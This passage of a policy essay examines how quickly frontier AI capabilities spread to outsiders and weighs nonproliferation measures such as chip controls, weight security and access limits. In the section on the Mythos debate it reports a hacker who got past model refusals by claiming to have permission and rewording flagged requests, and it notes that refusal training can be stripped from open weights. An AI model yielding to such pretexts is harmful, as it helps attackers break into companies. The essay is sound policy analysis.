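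Kaplan's figures also show how much a lab can add after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were similarly close in prediction and scored 127, 142.5 and 149. The gains came largely from reinforcement learning, which outsiders can also apply to a downloaded model. This helps explain why R1's method spread so quickly. But Anthropic runs thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and few outsiders could build or pay for anything similar.

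### Why the kinds of evidence disagree

The results that looked contradictory in earlier comparisons differ mostly in how much compute each attempt took and how much a lab had already supplied.

| Evidence | Cost of one serious attempt | What others supplied | Outsiders' result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix Prize | A laptop overnight | Data and a scoring rule | Passed the baseline in 6 days |
| NanoGPT speedrun | About $1 | Published methods | Invented Muon, adopted by large labs |
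| ARC-AGI-2 contest, 2026 | Tens of dollars | Open-weight models | At most 116 days behind |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About $9 million | News that o1 worked | 130 days behind on mathematics |
| Meta's OPT-175B | $1.7 million | A detailed paper on GPT-3 | 23 months behind |

As with the Netflix Prize, the time recorded for a contest excludes the organiser's preparation and, in recent years, a company's training of the model. Rebuilding a lab's work is likewise timed only from when the lab has shown that the idea works. Both measures omit the labs' most expensive work, so a record of days or months is correct for its own task but misleading as a measure of how fast the same people could have got there alone. Cost doesn't fully explain the delays, since Meta could easily have afforded to rebuild GPT-3 sooner, and its 23 months partly reflect limited interest in doing so.

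Outsiders can be quick at fitting an existing model onto cheaper hardware, fine-tuning it for a narrow task, writing software around it, speeding up code and testing new methods on small models. They are slow or absent where progress requires a large pretraining run, thousands of practice environments, expert-written data, or a test of whether a method still works at a thousand times the size. An open-weight lab with hundreds of millions of dollars can do this work, but usually later than the leading labs.

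### What cheap research agents could change

AI agents lower the cost of research labor, which most outsiders lack as well as compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Suppose an outside group has a hundredth of a lab's labor and a hundredth of its compute. Under the formula, it progresses at a hundredth of the lab's rate. If agents gave the group as much labor as the lab, its rate would rise to 0.01^0.45, or about an eighth of the lab's, so the shortage of compute would still leave it far behind. The exponents are assumptions. Running agents also uses compute, so a group with little compute would struggle to get that much labor.

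Labs use agents too, and have more experiments for them to run. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets METR's findings to mean that AI had at least doubled the company's rate of progress, which is roughly Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. METR attributed 80% of the speedup to AI. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half because Anthropic also increased its research compute, which a company would do if its researchers became more productive.

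Outside groups that could rent good agents would share in the speedup if agents alone produced most of it, but the labs would keep most of it if agents need a matching increase in compute. The speedrun trials fit the second case better, since agents with a fixed budget made gains quickly and then ran short of easy improvements. But people had already worked on that task for two years, and agents might find more improvements on a less explored problem.

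Labs also get their best agents before anyone else. 机器之心 reports that on Anthropic's index, an internal model from November 2026 scored 186.3, while Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, scored 179.4. Outsiders using the best released Claude model therefore had a weaker assistant than Anthropic had in-house.

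## What the record implies for nonproliferation

A shortage of compute keeps most outsiders behind the labs. Nonproliferation policy tries to prolong that shortage and close the ways around it, so that only a few actors have dangerous capabilities, such as designing a pathogen or writing attack code. Most critics of the policy accept that the danger is real, but they disagree about how long anyone can keep a capability from spreading and what governments should do in the meantime.

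### The case for restricting access

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the fullest case for nonproliferation in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They think the great powers can deter each other by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. Terrorists and small rogue states are harder to deter, so governments have to limit what these actors can get hold of.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights and research ideas from theft, and building safeguards into the models that the public can use. It argues that governments should treat chips like enriched uranium because compute largely determines what a model can do, and it cites a correlation of over 95% between the compute used to train a model and its benchmark scores. That correlation shows that larger training runs produce better models, but not that a given ability will keep requiring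 as much compute.

### How a $100 million capability comes to cost $1 million

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why an ability spreads even if nobody leaks or publishes anything. A developer spends *i* dollars on training. Hardware prices determine how many operations that money buys (*h*), and algorithms determine how well a model trained with that many operations performs (*a*):

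performance = *a*(*h*(*i*))

Both functions improve over time, so the same performance costs less each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The same money also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. Smaller developers reach abilities that only the leaders used to have, while the leaders use the same improvements to advance further.

By their figures, the price of a given amount of AI computing halves about every two years. Better algorithms halved the operations needed for a fixed image-recognition score every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together, these rates give 12/24 + 12/9 = 1.83 halvings a year, so the cost falls about 3.6-fold a year. A fall from $100 million to $1 million therefore takes log₂(100) = 6.64 halvings, or 3.6 years. The table starts from $100 million, the reported upper estimate for GPT-4, and is based on the leader doubling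 its spending every two years, a rate they also cite.

| Years later | Cost of matching the first model | Leader's spending on a new run | Leader's effective compute, relative to the first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million | 1x |
| 1 | $28 million | $141 million | 5x |
| 2 | $7.9 million | $200 million | 25x |
| 3 | $2.2 million | $283 million | 128x |
| 3.6 | $1 million | $351 million | 351x |

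A developer with $1 million begins with a hundredth of the leader's effective compute. After 3.6 years it can build the leader's original model, but by then it has only 1/351 of the leader's effective compute.

Two real cases suggest that 3.6 years is about right for a hundredfold fall in training cost. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, which is a hundredfold fall about every three and a half years. The cost of reproducing GPT-2 fell more slowly, at a rate of a hundredfold every five years. These costs exclude staff, failed runs and experiments. For GPT-3, failed runs and experiments brought the total computing bill to about four times that of the final run.

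Attackers don't have to wait for training to become cheap if a company publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was roughly such a release, about seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. At the rates in the table, a release like this saves a group with $1 million about three years of waiting. Running a model also gets cheaper. Mozilla estimates that the price of using a GPT-4-class model fell about 60-fold in 45 months.

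The leaders' advantage can help protect everyone else, for example if their models find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. But Pilz and colleagues warn that some abilities favour attackers. Even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a worse one.

### Toner's alternative

Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* argues from the same fall in costs. A policy aimed at the most capable current models can focus on the few companies with enormous computing clusters, but a policy against terrorism has to control a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, and more people can afford that ability each year.

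Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking. Eventually the traces in ordinary soil would be enough, and inspectors would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. Controls would become more intrusive and less effective. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that even with a real physical bottleneck, nuclear nonproliferation took enormous effort, including a treaty, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

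Toner proposes treating the lag between frontier models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which everyone knows what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments could use it to help utilities improve their computer security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many viruses. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues make a similar argument in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They add that controlling how AI spreads gets harder as the number of developers grows, and blocks useful applications as well as harmful ones.

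The two sides are closer than the titles suggest. Toner supports limited measures to delay the spread of dangerous abilities, and thinks labs can also allow more time to prepare by recognising those abilities earlier. She accuses Hendrycks and colleagues of wanting to stop proliferation indefinitely, but the April 2025 version of their paper says that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution" and gives governments time to make society more resilient. They still disagree about how much surveillance and control a delay can justify.

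Toner's argument covers misuse by people, but not AI systems that escape human control or agreements between the United States and China about the most advanced models, where she thinks some of the same chip controls could work.

### Secrecy about algorithms

Keeping methods secret only matters against rivals who could afford to use them. DeepSeek quickly matched o1, and Cottier estimates a six-month delay for GPT-3, which suggests that secrecy delays a well-funded lab by months. Secrecy probably delays small groups more, but they couldn't train a frontier model anyway.

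The labs have already become much more secretive. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and data in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. According to Pilz and colleagues, methods now spread mostly through leaks, independent discovery and people changing jobs. Stricter secrecy would have to restrict those people. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would backfire, because at most American AI companies more than a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals, and forcing them out would send their skills abroad.

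Cryptography offers a longer record. The essay *How Powerful AIs Get Cheap* recounts how the US government kept a near-monopoly on encryption research for over thirty years, until academics independently found and published the same methods in the late 1970s. Even then, RSA, one of those methods, spread slowly for more than a decade because personal computers weren't fast enough to run it until the early 1990s.

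### Protecting weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights skips the research and the training. The clearest precedent is Meta's LLaMA, which ran at a usable speed on a laptop 15 days after it leaked.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend limiting access to the weights to staff who need it, vetting employees more thoroughly, and having intelligence agencies share what they know about hackers' methods. A company could also announce that it had hidden backdoors in its weights, whether or not it had, to deter thieves from using them. These measures should stop terrorist groups and employees who want to release a model on principle, but Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible to keep out the most capable states.

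In January 2025, the US government issued a rule that extended export controls from chips to model weights (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). It began to withdraw the rule four months later.

Protecting weights requires much less surveillance of the public than the other strategies, but a single failure can eliminate the entire lead. It is also hard to judge how well it works, because a state that stole a model would have strong reason to keep the theft secret. And it protects only one company's model, so it stops mattering once another company publishes an equivalent.

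### Limits on access, and the Mythos debate

A company that keeps its weights private can still choose its customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Figueiredo (2026), in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, reports that a growing number of financial firms had access to the model by June.

Uren (2026) argues in the Lawfare article *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that such restrictions are already pointless. He describes a hacker with little skill who broke into at least 14 companies using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker told the models he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he got what he wanted by rewording the request. Uren concludes that nobody can tell authorised testing from crime without knowing who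 is asking, and that the same hacker could now do as well with an open-weight model on his own computer. He thinks governments should concentrate on securing computer systems, because keeping dangerous models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle".

The best reply is that Uren's evidence concerns ordinary hacking with models from late 2025, while Anthropic was restricting access to a much stronger model. In July, a month after the article, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was still far behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws. No open-weight model matched Claude Mythos 5 at attacking networks until Kimi K3.1 Pro, seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. During this lag, the kind AISI calls "preparation time", selected companies could search their own software with a better tool than criminals could download.

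The case of Uren's hacker is also a good argument for identity checks. Hendrycks and colleagues would lift the restrictions for verified customers, such as virologists at known institutions, and keep them for new anonymous accounts. Such checks give a company the information about its users that Uren says it lacks.

The seven months helped only organisations that found their flaws, fixed them and installed the fixes. The report on GLM 5.3 and Firefox suggests they may have little time to install them. Uren was therefore right about ordinary hacking and about where things were heading, but the restriction still had some value when he wrote.

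Companies also limit access to stop rivals from training on their models' answers, a practice called distillation. There is some evidence that this works. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed a November target for its next flagship, GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. One unnamed person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation.

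Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that it says performs as well as models three or four times its size. If so, the company has found a partial way around the delay. China's commerce ministry rejects the accusations of distillation. According to CSET's translation of its statement, the ministry points to how quickly Chinese models follow American ones, presumably because that leaves little time for copying.

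### Chip export controls

Chip controls can't stop someone from running a model they have already downloaded. Toner considers them useless against a person with eight graphics cards in a basement, but a realistic way to limit who can build a cluster for training frontier models. They affect criminals indirectly, by slowing the companies that publish weights, most of them Chinese, so everyone who downloads those weights has to wait longer.

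Until November 2026, those companies could rent chips abroad that they couldn't import. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) described Moonshot looking for such a deal on 6 November. The same month, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, issued a rule against this. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the existing restrictions.

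According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November and requires a licence for advanced chips in data centers that supply "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also requires a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American buyers.

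People familiar with Moonshot's plans told The Business Times that the company usually leaves six months between major releases, and expects that to become a year or more if it loses all access to overseas compute. Suppose each new model arrives two months behind the closed leaders, as K3.1 Pro did on Raschka's measure, and then falls one month further behind each month until the next release. The lag would average five months with six months between releases, and eight months with twelve. Releases from other labs would reduce both averages, though the rule also restricts other Chinese labs.

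That is only a forecast by unnamed people about a complete cutoff that hasn't happened. Moonshot also releases updates between its major models, and K3.1 Pro came only about 100 days after K3.

Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China despite export controls. If an H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is about a million H100s. Linked together and running at 30% of their peak speed, they would finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about four days, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less compute than that. The chips are presumably scattered among many owners, but the estimate suggests that controls won't stop China from carrying out any single training run. Controls can still reduce the number of experiments its labs can run, which use most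 of the compute.

### Restrictions on publishing weights

Publishing a model's weights does the most to shorten the wait for people who can't train a model themselves, and it can't be undone. AISI notes that once others have copies, the developer can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and that people with the weights can often easily remove the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

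Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on publishing models that match an expert virologist, based on the treaty against biological weapons. The ban would have to bind every country with a capable lab. In August 2026, by Mozilla's count, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, had open weights. Chinese companies had built seven of those eight, so an American ban on American releases would hardly have changed the list.

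Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Moonshot said it had removed material on cyberattacks before releasing K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor. The removal erased about a sixth of the improvement, and AISI still found the model comparable to Claude Mythos 5 at attacking networks. Much of a model's hacking ability probably comes from ordinary skill at programming and planning, which no developer wants to remove. Outsiders may also be able to restore some of the missing knowledge cheaply, since fine-tuning works best on narrow tasks.

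The American debate has mostly been about Chinese models. In July, Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had defended open-weight models in general while accusing Moonshot of copying one of Anthropic's models. By September, in Mozilla's words, Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". The debate resumed in November, when the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, as The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

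Bans of this kind might reduce American companies' dependence on Chinese suppliers, or protect them from hidden flaws in the models. But the bans would do little for nonproliferation, because a criminal can keep using a copy that a law-abiding company has to delete.

Anthropic's chief executive has written that open models "potentially present a higher risk", but wants safety tests for all powerful models, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). A Lawfare article warns that mandatory approval before release may reward good relations with the government more than safety if the standards are unclear, and that it does nothing about dangerous models that companies use only internally.

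### Whether many small contributors could undermine a compute cap

Some proposals would limit the compute used to train a model. If governments agreed on a limit of 10^25 operations, which GPT-4 was the first model to pass, inspectors would have a large installation to look for, because a run of that size takes about 4,300 H100s for 90 days.

Better algorithms weaken the cap even if everyone obeys it. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the rate that Barnett cites, a developer could reach the same ability after four years with 1/81 of the compute, or about 53 chips for 90 days. To hold abilities constant, the governments would have to cut the limit to a third of its level every year and look for smaller and smaller installations.

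Distributed contributors could keep some AI progress going even if the big labs stopped. A cap on compute would not affect the cheap, small-scale research that produced Muon and about half of the innovations Barnett studied. Governments could not easily forbid this research, since people can train small models at home.

Several findings suggest that the crowd's contribution would be much smaller than threefold a year. New inventions made the NanoGPT speedrun only about 1.3 times faster a year. At that rate, the limit would still require about 1,500 chips after four years. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the algorithmic gains up to 2023 to changes that help mainly in large runs. Moonshot tested whether Muon, a promising small-scale method, worked far above the limit. Under a cap, nobody could run such a test without violating it.

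That restriction would also be dangerous because ideas that nobody had tried at scale would accumulate in public, and the first country to abandon the agreement could test them all at once. A cap on compute would probably hold for some years against hobbyists, but for less time against professional researchers who focused fully on efficiency. Governments would also have to count reinforcement learning towards the limit, since Anthropic's figures show how much it can add after pretraining.

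### What a few months are worth

How much a delay helps depends on how long the defences take. In this invented example, work on three defences begins on the day a lab announces a dangerous ability, and the public gets the ability either 7 or 10 months later.

| Defence | Time needed | Exposed after a 7-month delay | Exposed after a 10-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing known flaws in one company's software | 4 months | 0 | 0 |
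| Fixing the same flaws across an industry | 9 months | 2 months | 0 |
| Replacing old control systems at power stations | 36 months | 29 months | 26 months |

The case for a delay is strongest for defences like the one in the middle row, where three more months remove the danger entirely. Even defences that take years benefit, since every month of delay is a month less of exposure. Some delays also have little downside. Companies already hold back their strongest models for a while, and Toner calls that friction valuable. Waiting also keeps options open, because a company can't take back a model once it has published it.

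The case against starts with the bottom row, where three more months remove only a tenth of the exposure. Replacing equipment and developing vaccines take years, and frontier models keep improving in the meantime. At the pace Mozilla estimated, the length of tasks that closed models can handle grows about 2.4-fold during a seven-month delay. Defenders may therefore face a new threat before they deal with the last one. Toner admits that her strategy could fail if several threats arrive within a few years.

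The drawbacks of delays can also be larger than they appear. Tracking chips and checking customers burdens many people who mean no harm. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* argues that relying too much on denying access weakens American security, because the important work is hardening and monitoring the systems people use.

Some attackers already use AI without relying on open weights. Semafor cites a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria use AI, mostly closed models, to plan attacks.
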